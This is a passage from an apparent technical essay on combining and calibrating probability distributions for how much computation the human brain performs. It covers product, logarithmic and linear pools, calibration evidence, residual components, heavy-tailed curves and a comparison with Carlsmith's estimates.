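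### Three rules and their results

Forecasters have simpler ways to combine curves. In the formulas below, x is an exponent (15 for 1e15 FLOP/s), p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three curves, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that add up to one. ∝ means the forecaster rescales the result so that the total probability is one.

> product rule: p(x) ∝ p₁(x) × p₂(x) × p₃(x)
>
> logarithmic pool: p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × p₃(x)^w₃
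>
> linear pool: p(x) = w₁ × p₁(x) + w₂ × p₂(x) + w₃ × p₃(x)

The example uses weights of 0.6 for mechanism, 0.2 for vision and 0.2 for bandwidth.

Multiplying normal curves produces another normal curve. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the sum of the original precisions. Here these are 1, 0.25 and 0.44, for a total of 1.69, so the standard deviation is 1 ÷ √1.69, or 0.77. The mean is the average of the original means, weighted by precision:

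> (1 × 15 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.44 × 16.8) ÷ 1.69 = 15.6

For the logarithmic pool, the forecaster multiplies each line's precision by its weight and adds the results. The total is 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.089 = 0.739, and the pooled distribution has a mean of 15.3 and a standard deviation of 1.16.

The linear pool has a mean of 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.2 × 16.8, or 15.56. Its variance is the weighted average of the three variances, 1.85, plus 0.53 for the spread of the three means, which gives a standard deviation of 1.54. The pool's upper tail is longer than its lower one, so it isn't a normal curve and the interval has to be calculated numerically.

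| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Credence that 1e15 is enough | Chance that more than 1e18 is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 15.6 | 0.77 | 14.4 to 16.9 | 21% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 15.3 | 1.16 | 13.4 to 17.2 | 40% | 1% |
| Linear pool | 15.6 | 1.54 | 13.3 to 18.4 | 38% | 7.5% |

The means are within a factor of about two of each other in FLOP/s, so the choice of rule has little effect on the centre of the combined distribution, but it has a large effect on the tails. The chance of needing more than 1e18 FLOP/s is about 75 times higher with the linear pool than with the product rule.

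The product rule also gives the lowest credence that 1e15 is enough. Its mean is almost the same as the linear pool's, but its curve is so narrow that most of it lies above 15. The linear pool's median, 15.4, is lower than its mean because the vision and bandwidth curves stretch its upper tail.

The energy ceiling comes last and changes very little, because the linear pool puts 0.04% of its probability above 7e21 FLOP/s and the other two rules put even less.

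### When each rule is right

The product rule is valid when the lines of evidence are independent and each one is sound. For example, three laboratories could use it to combine their measurements of the same length if their errors were unrelated. The lines of evidence on brain compute aren't independent, and the table of correlations shows how much the product rule would overstate the precision of the combined estimate.

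Multiplying the three curves also requires each one to reflect only its own evidence. Before looking at any evidence, a forecaster may think that very low and very high figures are unlikely, and may let that opinion influence all three curves. Multiplying them then counts the opinion three times. To correct this, the forecaster would have to divide the product twice by the curve for the original opinion.

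The logarithmic pool suits lines that are different interpretations of the same underlying evidence. If the three curves were identical, each with a standard deviation of 1, this pool would return the same curve, whereas the product rule would reduce the standard deviation to 0.58. The two rules differ only in the weights they give the lines. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), which concerns probabilities of single events, gives calibrated and independent experts a weight of one each, as in the product rule. It gives N completely redundant experts a weight of 1 ÷ N each, as in a logarithmic pool with equal weights.

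A forecaster can also choose weights that add up to a number between one and three, such as 1.5 when the effective number is 1.5. Raising the example's weights to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 leaves the logarithmic pool's mean at 15.3 and lowers its standard deviation to 0.95, close to the 15.2 and 0.98 that Winkler's method gives for the same correlation. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but both results depend on the guessed correlation and assume that every line of evidence is sound.

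The linear pool doesn't need that assumption. It is the right method when exactly one of the curves is right, nobody knows which, and each curve's weight is the probability that it is the right one. If the mechanism curve has a 60% chance of being right and the other two have a 20% chance each, the rules of probability give a linear pool with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The difference is clearest when two curves conflict. Suppose their means are 13 and 19, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The product rule gives a mean of 16 and a 90% interval of 14.8 to 17.2, but each original curve has only about 3% of its probability in that range. An equal logarithmic pool has the same mean and a somewhat wider interval. An equal linear pool has peaks around 13 and 19, with very little probability between them. Two sound estimates with independent errors would almost never be this far apart, so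 at least one is probably unsound, and in that case the true figure is unlikely to be near the middle.

The example's curves don't conflict so badly. The mechanism and bandwidth means differ by 1.8 orders of magnitude, about one standard deviation of the difference between two independent estimates with these widths. But agreement within such wide limits doesn't show that both methods are sound. The doubts about whether to update every synapse, how to scale up from a retina and how to count a message are larger than the ordinary errors in each method. The linear pool therefore seems the safest of the three rules for this question, although its weights still don't allow for the possibility that none of the lines of evidence is sound.

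### Formal properties of the pools

Another way to choose a rule is to decide which properties it should have. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys this literature and classifies the solutions. Two of the properties are useful here.

One desirable property of a pooling method is that the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the separate lines give to that event. The linear pool has this property. The three credences that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough are 50%, 31% and 12%, and their weighted average is the 38% in the table. The logarithmic pool lacks it, since pooling the entire curves gives 40% at 1e15 FLOP/s, while pooling only the three credences gives 36%. A forecaster who uses the logarithmic pool therefore has to decide whether to combine curves or single probabilities.

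The other property is that when new evidence bears on every line in the same way, it shouldn't matter whether the forecaster adjusts the curves before or after combining them. The logarithmic pool has this property. For instance, trusting the energy ceiling at 90% multiplies the probability above it by 0.1, before rescaling. Adjusting each curve this way gives a combined factor of 0.1^0.6 × 0.1^0.2 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.1. The product rule gives 0.001 because it counts the ceiling three times. The linear pool generally gives different results for the two orders unless the forecaster also revises the weights. The easiest solution is to apply the ceiling once, after combining the curves.

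Neither pool has both properties, so this approach doesn't settle the choice between them. Gneiting and Ranjan instead judge pools by how well calibrated their forecasts are.

### Why linear pools come out too wide

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated if the forecasts differ and each has some weight.

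Suppose rain falls on half of all days, and two forecasters with unrelated evidence each give an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. Each forecaster's evidence favours rain by four to one, so the combined evidence favours it by sixteen to one, a probability of 94%. The linear pool averages the two forecasts and gives 80%, which is underconfident. If the two forecasters had looked at the same evidence, 80% would be correct.

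Gneiting and Ranjan proved more generally that combining different calibrated distributions in a linear pool produces one that is too wide. After each outcome, one can look up how much probability a forecaster had placed below the value that occurred. If the forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. The linear pool's probability is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. Averaging reduces their variation unless they are perfectly correlated, so too many outcomes fall near the middle of the pooled distribution and too few in its tails.

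The linear pool's extra width counts against it only if the original curves are about as wide as they should be. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that the curves people combine are often too narrow, and that the extra width helps explain why linear pools work well in practice. The example's curves are very likely too narrow, because each leaves out the possibility that its method is unsound. But the linear pool may not add the right amount of width. It adds more when the three curves are further apart, and that distance has no fixed connection with how much too narrow each curve is.

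Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed linear pool is one way to correct the width. It passes the linear pool's cumulative probabilities through a curve with two adjustable settings. Setting both to 1 leaves the linear pool unchanged, while setting both to 2 shrinks its 90% interval in the example from 13.3–18.4 to about 14.0–17.3. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which compares this method with the linear pool, the settings and weights have to come from training data. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day, but nobody has observed an outcome for brain compute, so a forecaster estimating it has no reason to choose 2 over 1 or 3.

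The amount of correction also depends on how much each forecaster knows that the others don't. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), an average should move further towards certainty when there are more forecasters with more expertise and more varied backgrounds, and less when they collaborate, share resources or face a harder problem. Estimating brain compute is hard and the forecasters share many sources, so there is little reason to make the linear pool much narrower.

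### Averaging quantiles

A forecaster can average the three budgets at each probability level, such as the three medians or the three 95% points, instead of averaging probabilities at each budget as the linear pool does. If the original curves are normal, the combined curve is also normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the weighted averages of theirs. In the example, the mean is 15.56, the standard deviation is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3, and the 90% interval runs from 13.4 to 17.7.

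*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as a linear pool but a smaller variance. In its test on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, the quantile average did better both when the linear pool was too narrow and when it was too wide.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found the opposite in 49 studies that asked experts for their judgements. Cooke tested whether the true answers fell inside and outside each method's intervals about as often as they should. At the usual 5% level, quantile averages failed in 28 of the 49 studies, equally weighted linear pools in two, and pools weighted by the experts' performance in three. The quantile averages were the narrowest and therefore the most informative, but narrow intervals are little use if they are often wrong.

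The two results are compatible if the expert panels were more overconfident or disagreed more than the economists. Estimating brain compute is more like Cooke's studies, because the evidence comes from a few judgements on an unfamiliar subject, without regular feedback. So his results are a good reason to prefer averaging probabilities, even though averaging them probably makes the curve too wide when the inputs are good.

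Another option is to take the median of the credences at each budget. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that this gives better calibration than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. With only three lines of evidence, though, the median is just the middle credence, which at 1e15 FLOP/s is the vision curve's 31%. This doesn't account for the forecaster's view that the mechanism estimate deserves the most weight.

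### Choosing weights without a track record

When forecasters have a long record, software can choose the weights. Stacking, for example, finds the weights that would have given the best predictions on data the models hadn't seen. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes Bayesian versions of the beta-transformed pool that did substantially better than the ordinary linear pool in simulations and on real data.

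These methods need a lot of data when the sources are dependent. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of past cases needed to learn a nearly optimal combination can grow exponentially with the number of experts, because the method has to learn every pattern of correlation between them from examples. If the experts' information is independent once the outcome is known, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on the number of experts. A forecaster of brain compute has dependent lines of evidence and no past cases, and so has to set the weights by judgement.

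Carlsmith describes his conclusions as a "subjective synthesis" of the evidence, and he didn't use a formula. The example's weights reflect his preference for the mechanism estimates, but the numbers are illustrative. He could reasonably have agreed with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, or with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ajeya Cotra also used judgement to weight the approaches in her AI forecast.

The meaning of a weight depends on the pooling rule, which can help a forecaster choose a rule. In a linear pool, the weight on a line of evidence can be the probability that its curve is the right one to use. To weight the bandwidth curve, for example, a forecaster can ask how likely it is to be the right one, assuming that exactly one of the three curves is. In a logarithmic pool, a weight is closer to a measure of how much separate information the line contains, and the forecaster has no comparable question to ask.

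Under any of the rules, a forecaster can easily penalise a line twice for the same fault. The example's vision curve is wide because nobody knows how to scale from the retina to the whole brain, so giving it a low weight for that reason would count the same doubt twice. The effect is strongest in the logarithmic pool, which combines weight with precision. The mechanism line has a weight of 0.6 but accounts for 81% of that pool's mean, which is why the mean is lower than under the other two rules. A low weight should reflect only the doubts that the curve's width leaves out, such as the possibility that the retina is too unlike the cortex for any scaling factor to make sense.

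The number of published estimates is also a poor basis for weights. Most published figures are mechanism estimates, so weighting every figure equally would give that method most of the total weight. In simulations for *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023), one rule that was optimal for five independent sources did worse when a large correlated group was added, because it tended to ignore the independent sources. To avoid this, a forecaster can first give each line of evidence a weight, then divide that weight among the line's estimates. If Christiano's comparison with a V100 were added to the example, it would take part of the bandwidth line's 0.2, and the other two weights would not change.

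Using equal weights as a check raises the linear pool's median from 15.4 to 15.8, a factor of 2.6 in FLOP/s. It also lowers the credence that 1e15 is enough from 38% to 31% and raises the chance of needing more than 1e18 from 7.5% to 12%. Switching from the linear pool to the product rule would move the median by a factor of less than two, but it would change both of those probabilities more than equal weights do. A forecaster who cares mainly about the tails should therefore spend more time on dependence and the choice of rule than on the weights.

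### A special rule for sufficient budgets

All of these rules treat the lines of evidence as competing estimates of one quantity. But the methods Carlsmith compared mainly support claims that a budget is enough, and such claims call for a different rule. The derivation below starts from the definition of a sufficient budget and is not a published result.

Suppose two arguments both conclude that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough. One describes a simplified model of neurons, and the other describes an artificial system that would do the brain's tasks in a different way. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so if either argument is sound, 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, even if the other is wrong. The credence that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough therefore can't be lower than the credence that the stronger argument is sound.

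Let the forecaster have a credence of 0.5 that the first argument is sound and 0.3 that the second is. Averaging gives 0.4, which is too low. It would mean that the forecaster became less confident in the budget after hearing a second argument in its favour. The correct formula for the chance that at least one argument is sound is:

> P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The answer depends on the overlap between the arguments:

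- If the second argument can be sound only when the first is, the result is 0.5, the lowest possible value.
- If the two are independent, both are sound with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the result is 0.65.
- If they can't both be sound, the result is 0.8, the highest possible value.

Arguments about the brain usually fall between the first two cases. If both arguments depend partly on whether simple models are adequate, learning that one is sound should raise the forecaster's confidence in the other. Suppose learning that the first is sound raises the credence in the second from 0.3 to 0.45. The probability that both are sound is then 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, and the probability that at least one is sound is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.225 = 0.575. The credence that a budget of 1e15 is enough may need to be slightly higher, because the budget could be enough for a reason that neither argument mentions.

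Treating arguments as independent can cause a large error when there are many of them. Ten arguments that each had a 10% chance of being sound would give a combined credence of 65% if they were independent. If all ten relied on the same doubtful premise, the correct figure could be as low as 10%. A forecaster should group the arguments that share a premise before using the formula.

The credence of 0.5 has to take account of everything the forecaster knows, including evidence from other lines that the budget is too small. If a study shows that dendrites do essential work that the simplified neuron model omits, the chance that the first argument is sound falls, and so does the minimum for the combined credence. But when an argument that a budget is enough fails, that alone doesn't show the budget is too small. If a vision comparison fails because nobody knows how to scale it, 1e15 may still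 be enough.

It is harder to say whether the rule applies to the example's curves. At 1e15 FLOP/s the mechanism curve gives 50%, and the linear pool gives 38%, which is below that apparent minimum. But the 50% is conditional on the mechanism method being sound. If the forecaster has a credence of 80% that it is, the mechanism line alone supports a minimum of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which is close to what both pools give. A credence of 95% would raise the minimum to 47.5%, and the pools would then be too low. The pooling weight of 0.6 can't be used as this credence, because pooling weights must sum to 1, while credences in the methods need not, since two methods can both be sound.

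The other difficulty is that the bandwidth curve gives only a 12% chance that 1e15 is enough. If that low figure reflects real evidence that the brain's tasks need more, it should reduce the forecaster's confidence in the mechanism argument. But AI Impacts estimated how much computing power a machine with the brain's communication rate would typically have, which may be more than its tasks need. On that reading, the bandwidth estimate supports budgets around 6e16 but is only weak evidence that 1e15 is too small, so averaging it with the mechanism curve makes 1e15 look less adequate than it should.

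The rule is easiest to apply to the energy bound, which is already one-sided. If the energy argument makes the forecaster 90% confident that 7e21 FLOP/s is enough, any combined distribution should give that budget at least 90%. All three results in the example give it well over 99%. The minimum is more useful at 1e15 FLOP/s, where it can show that pooling has wrongly counted a weak argument for a budget as evidence against it.

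## Checking that the distribution is wide enough

The linear pool gives a 90% chance that brain compute is between about 2e13 and 3e18 FLOP/s, and about a 0.2% chance that it is above 1e21. Nobody has observed the true figure, so a forecaster can't check these probabilities directly. The best available evidence is how often other people's intervals for other quantities have contained the true value.

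### How often stated intervals miss

Alpert and Raiffa (1969), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, asked students who knew the basics of decision analysis to estimate uncertain quantities. For each, they gave a median, two quartiles and two extreme values. The true value should fall between the quartiles half the time. In most groups the extremes were the 1% and 99% points, so only 2% of true values should have fallen outside them as "surprises".

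*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) collects the results. In one group's 880 sets of answers, 46% of the true values were surprises, meaning they fell outside the extreme values given. Another group gave 0.1% and 99.9% points, so 0.2% of the true values should have been surprises, but 40% were. In two later groups, 39% of the true values were surprises and 33% fell between the quartiles. After Alpert and Raiffa showed these two groups their results and urged them to spread their extreme values, surprises fell to 23%.

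If the errors followed a normal curve, those two groups would have needed to set their quartiles about 1.6 times as far apart to hold half the true values, and their extremes 2.7 times as far apart to hold 98%. Because the extremes need a larger correction, a forecaster who widens a normal curve just enough to fix the middle may still leave its tails too thin.

Other researchers repeated the experiment in the 1970s. Hession and McCarthy found 47% surprises in about 2,000 sets of answers. Brown gave people the historical data for each question and still found 42%, even though they could have avoided every surprise on 11 of the 14 questions by using the highest and lowest values in the data. Selvidge found only 10%, but many of her questions were about the students' own group. Alpert and Raiffa's students had also done better on questions like that.

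Expertise doesn't reliably prevent ranges that are too narrow. In two studies by Murphy and Winkler, weather forecasters gave well-calibrated ranges for the next day's high temperature. But in a study by Staël von Holstein, where forecasters predicted temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, about 30% of the actual values fell outside their ranges.

More recent evidence points the same way, though it isn't a replication of the original experiment. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) reports that experts gave 75% intervals for four outcomes, and fewer than half of the outcomes fell within those intervals. Laypeople did worse, even those who scored well on a numeracy test. All four outcomes depended on how severe one pandemic became, so this is weaker evidence than misses on unrelated outcomes would be.

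### Errors in published measurements

Scientists' error bars also tend to be too narrow. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined past measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light, and found that the stated uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. Physicists make these measurements with great care, so the bias isn't limited to students guessing at unfamiliar facts.

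Measurements can also agree and still be wrong. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) discusses "bandwagon effects", in which measurements made around the same time tend to agree. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low.

Particle physicists widen their error bars when results disagree too much. *Implementing Errors on Errors* (2025) describes the Particle Data Group's rule, which multiplies the combined uncertainty by a scale factor:

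> S = the larger of 1 and √(χ² ÷ (N − 1))

N is the number of results. To find χ², one divides each result's distance from the weighted average by its stated error, squares the quotient and adds up the squares. If the errors are independent and correctly stated, χ² should be around N − 1. For the three curves in the example, χ² is about 1.0 and N − 1 is 2, so S is 1 and the rule adds no width. This gives little assurance that the distribution is wide enough, because the speed-of-light measurements also agreed with each other.

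The brain has close to one glial cell for every neuron, but neuroscience textbooks long stated that it has ten. The 2009 study that produced the figure of 86 billion neurons, based on four male brains, corrected this error. Sandberg cites the study, whose title begins "Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells".

Correcting the glia-to-neuron ratio has a modest effect on the estimate of brain compute. If a glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, the old ratio would multiply the total by 11 instead of 2, a difference of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The error matters more as a warning that input ranges may be too narrow. The example's synapse count has a standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude, which makes a tenfold error about a one-in-a-thousand event, yet the tenfold error in the glia-to-neuron ratio went uncorrected for decades. This single case is remembered because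 it was wrong, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Each curve in the example describes what the forecaster should believe if its method is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. They were writing about very unlikely catastrophes, but their formula applies to any event X and any argument A:

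> P(X) = P(X if A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X if A is unsound) × P(A is unsound)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Nearly all of the risk then comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

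Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or the calculations may contain a mistake. For a mechanism estimate, the theory is that signals between cells do the brain's computing, and the model assigns 1 to 100 FLOPs to each spike. Calculation errors do occur in this field, such as the figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's table that should have been ten times higher. Ord and colleagues report that about 11% of statistical results in one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

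Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower a probability as easily as raise it. But when an argument gives an extremely low probability, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt tends to raise it. The same is true of the tails of a distribution. Doubt about the methods hardly changes the 38% credence that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, but it can greatly raise the chance of needing more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

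Another objection is that no argument can remove the doubt completely. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces it, because both would have to fail. The lines of evidence on brain compute aren't independent, so they reduce the doubt less.

### Adding a residual component

To apply the formula, a forecaster can add a fourth curve to the linear pool, called a residual component, for the case that none of the other three is sound. The forecaster has to judge this curve's weight separately. Suppose the mechanism, vision and bandwidth methods have a 20%, 50% and 60% chance of being unsound, respectively. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three methods are unsound is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%. If the other two are unsound whenever the mechanism method is, the chance is 20%. The example gives the residual component a weight of 10%.

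The residual component also needs a shape. The example spreads it evenly over the exponents from 13 to 25. A third of that range is above 21, so the chance that brain compute exceeds 1e21 FLOP/s is:

> 0.9 × 0.18% + 0.1 × 33.3% = 3.5%

That is about twenty times the linear pool's original figure, and the residual component supplies 95% of it.

The energy ceiling now makes a noticeable difference. Trusting it at 90% reduces the probability that the brain's computing power exceeds 7e21 FLOP/s from 2.7% to 0.3%, and the probability that it exceeds 1e21 FLOP/s from 3.5% to 1.1%.

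The upper limit of 1e25 matches Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating the brain's chemistry, but the forecaster could set it higher. The table shows the results for other limits, including the highest published estimate (1e28) and the figure for tracking individual molecules (1e43).

| Limits of the residual component | Above 1e21, before the ceiling | Above 7e21, before the ceiling | Above 7e21, after the ceiling | Above 1e21, after the ceiling |
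|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 to 1e22 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| 1e10 to 1e25 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1e13 to 1e25 | 3.5% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 1e13 to 1e28 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1e13 to 1e43 | 7.5% | 7.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Before the ceiling is applied, the choice of limits changes the probability of more than 1e21 by a factor of almost six. Afterwards the choice hardly matters, because the ceiling removes most of the probability that the higher limits add. The weight of the residual component matters more. With limits of 1e13 and 1e25, the probability of more than 1e21 after the ceiling is 0.6% if the weight is 5%, and 2.2% if it is 20%.

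These results depend on still trusting the ceiling when the other methods have failed. But if all three methods failed, the brain would probably work in a way that nobody expected, and its smallest useful operation might take more than one FLOP to match. With only 50% trust in the ceiling, the chance of more than 1e21 is 2.2%, and of more than 7e21 is 1.3%.

The linear pool alone gives a 90% interval of 13.3 to 18.4 on the logarithmic scale. With the residual component and the ceiling at 90%, the interval is 13.4 to 19.1. All of the extra width is at the top. The residual component starts at 1e13, so it slightly reduces the probability of anything lower.

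### Heavier tails

A forecaster can also allow for large errors by replacing the normal curve with one that has more probability far from the centre. A common choice is the Student-t distribution, which *VERaiPHY* (2026), a paper on statistical methods in physics, recommends when errors look roughly normal but large ones are more common. Its height at the exponent x is proportional to:

> [1 + (x − μ)² ÷ (ν × σ²)] ^ (−(ν + 1) ÷ 2)

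Here μ is the centre, σ sets the width and ν controls the tails. When ν is large, the curve is almost normal. When ν is 1, it is a Cauchy curve, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Student-t curves arise when someone has to estimate the width of a normal curve from a few observations. For example, five observations give ν = 4.

The table compares three versions of the mechanism curve. All three have a median of 10^15 FLOP/s and a 90% interval from 10^13.4 to 10^16.6 FLOP/s.

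| Curve | 50% interval | Chance of more than 1e18 | Chance of more than 1e21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14.3 to 15.7 | 0.13% | 1 in a billion |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 14.4 to 15.6 | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| Cauchy | 14.7 to 15.3 | 2.8% | 1.4% |

A one-in-a-billion chance is impossible to defend when the method itself might be wrong, so the normal curve needs either heavier tails or a residual component. A Cauchy curve with the same 90% interval puts half its probability within a factor of 1.8 of the median. That is far too precise for a mechanism estimate, so a forecaster who uses a Cauchy curve should widen all of it.

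Heavy tails do seem to occur in practice. A reader's comment under a 2025 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman cites evidence that errors in frontier physics often follow nearly Cauchy curves. For brain compute, though, a residual component has two advantages over a symmetric heavy-tailed curve. It makes the forecaster state how likely the methods are to fail, and it can weight high and low figures differently.

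### Comparing the result with earlier estimates

The spread of published figures offers a rough check. Sandberg gives a median of 1e18 for the estimates that AI Impacts collected, so half of them are at or above a level that the linear pool gives only a 7.5% chance of exceeding. If they were all independent estimates of the quantity in the forecaster's question, the pool would look much too low and too narrow.

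Many of the highest estimates are for emulating the brain in detail, which is a different quantity from the brain's computing power. Sandberg also warns that the estimates mix different kinds of operation.

Keeping only comparable estimates creates the opposite problem. The nine that Carlsmith lists fit the pool fairly well, but most of them share a method, so their agreement is weak evidence. A forecaster can therefore use published estimates to find a possibility they have overlooked, but not to set the width of the distribution.

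### When a distribution is too wide

A distribution can also be too wide. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that someone who always states the overall frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about individual cases. A forecaster who spread their credence evenly over the exponents from 12 to 25 would rarely be surprised, but would give a 31% chance to figures above 1e21. They would be ignoring the low firing rates that the brain's energy supply allows and the modest computation that artificial vision needs. Their forecast would also be of little use for estimating AI timelines. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) describes a similar disagreement among physicists over whether error bars should favour safety or precision.

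The main risk is correcting for overconfidence more than once. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), Gelman notes that people who know their intervals tend to be too narrow may already have widened them. He suggests starting with a quick, uncorrected range, multiplying its width by 1.5 to get a 50% interval, and then tripling the width of that interval to get a 95% interval. For positive quantities, he widens the range on a logarithmic scale.

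Gelman's rule makes an already generous range far too wide. It would turn Carlsmith's mechanism range of 1e13 to 1e17 into a 50% interval of 1e12 to 1e18 and a 95% interval of 1e6 to 1e24. The rule is meant to correct quick guesses, but Carlsmith's range already covers the kinds of model he finds plausible.

The example adds width in three places. The individual curves allow for errors in their inputs, the linear pool allows for disagreement between methods, and the residual component allows for the possibility that all the methods fail. This is reasonable only if each step accounts for a different source of uncertainty.

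### Signs and tests

Some signs suggest that a distribution is too narrow:

- Changing one doubtful assumption moves the answer outside the 90% interval.
- A serious estimate of the same quantity falls where the curve has almost no probability.
- The width reflects only the uncertainty in measured inputs, such as cell counts.

Others suggest that it is too wide:

- It gives real probability to budgets that no known argument supports.
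- The forecaster is more confident about particular budgets than the curve is.
- The same doubt has widened the curve at more than one step.

Asking for the same estimate in two ways can reveal excess confidence. In an experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, people who stated values for given probabilities had 34% surprises, compared with 5% for people who stated probabilities for given values. A forecaster who has drawn a 90% interval should therefore also ask, "How likely is it that 1e18 FLOP/s would not be enough?" If the answer is 15% but the curve gives 7.5%, the forecaster needs to revise one of them.

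The forecaster can make the same comparison by imagining two bets with equal prizes. One pays if brain compute falls outside the 90% interval, and the other pays if the forecaster draws the one red ball from a bag of ten. If the forecaster prefers the first bet, the interval is too narrow by their own standards, and if they prefer the second, it is too wide. But this test checks only whether the forecaster is consistent. When Pitz offered six people bets based on ranges they had given earlier, they strongly preferred to bet on the middle, even though people's ranges in such experiments are usually too narrow.

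Removing one line of evidence at a time shows how much the result depends on each. This test rescales the remaining weights to total one and omits the residual component and the ceiling.

| Lines used | Median | 90% interval | Chance of more than 1e18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 15.4 | 13.3 to 18.4 | 7.5% |
| Without mechanism | 16.5 | 13.3 to 19.3 | 19% |
| Without vision | 15.3 | 13.5 to 18.1 | 5% |
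| Without bandwidth | 15.1 | 13.2 to 17.7 | 4% |

The median moves by at most about one order of magnitude and stays well inside the original interval, so no single line of evidence determines roughly where the answer falls. The upper tail is much less stable, because the mechanism curve is narrow and has most of the weight.

Finally, a forecaster can imagine learning that the true figure is far from the median and ask how surprising that would be. A figure of 1e20 would be easy to explain if dendrites or chemistry inside synapses turned out to perform computations that no program can simplify, and the residual component allows for that. A figure below 1e13 would also be easy to explain if large groups of neurons do what a computer could do with a few numbers, but the example gives this only a 2.6% chance, even with the residual component. Starting that component at 1e10 instead of 1e13 would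 raise the chance to 4.6%, which seems more reasonable because many of the arguments about redundancy support lower figures.

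## Reporting the distribution and using it in a forecast

Most people who want a probability distribution over brain compute plan to use it in another calculation, usually a forecast of when AI will match human abilities. Each person who passes the distribution on can narrow it, widen it or move its centre, often without noticing.

### Carlsmith's synthesis

Carlsmith used judgement, not a formula, to conclude that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough and that more than 1e21 is unlikely to be needed. He also gives probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a neuron-by-neuron model that can do the brain's tasks. The table compares these probabilities with the worked example, including its residual component and energy ceiling.

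| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith, neuron-by-neuron model | Worked example, any program |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% | 3% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% | 35% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% | 43% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% | 18% |
| Above 1e21 | 5% | 1% |

The example allows any program, including ones far more efficient than a model of every neuron, so it should give low budgets more probability than Carlsmith does. Instead, it gives budgets below 1e13 only a fifth as much. It also gives less probability to figures above 1e21. A forecaster who had produced the right-hand column should therefore re-examine both tails.

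Carlsmith has several kinds of reasons for his percentages. He gives 15% to figures below 1e13, partly because neurons may fire less than once every ten seconds on average, and partly because one FLOP might cover several spikes. His 20% for 1e17 to 1e21 reflects the large networks that imitate single neurons, the chance that synapses need constant updating, possible mistakes he hasn't thought of, and his expectation that a fair number of experts would name figures in that range. Some of the 5% he gives to figures above 1e21 comes from doubt about what the question means.

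Working by judgement let him use evidence that doesn't fit a pooling formula. For instance, he treats the visual cortex estimates only as a weak sign that his mechanism range isn't far too low. A pooling weight can't express that because it applies to the whole curve.

The drawback is that nobody else can repeat the calculation. A reader who distrusts the energy arguments can't remove them and see how the 5% changes, or tell how far Carlsmith allowed for methods that share assumptions. He warns that the probabilities aren't especially robust and kept shifting somewhat even in the last stages of the project.

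The estimates in his summary run from 1e12, scaled up from Moravec's retina estimate, to the energy ceiling of 7e21, and the mechanism range he finds plausible is 1e13 to 1e17. His two main conclusions, 1e15 and 1e21, are also easy to misread as the ends of a range that his methods converged on. Someone who took their midpoint, 1e18, as his best estimate would be about a thousand times above the median he gives for a neuron-by-neuron model.

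### From the brain to a training run

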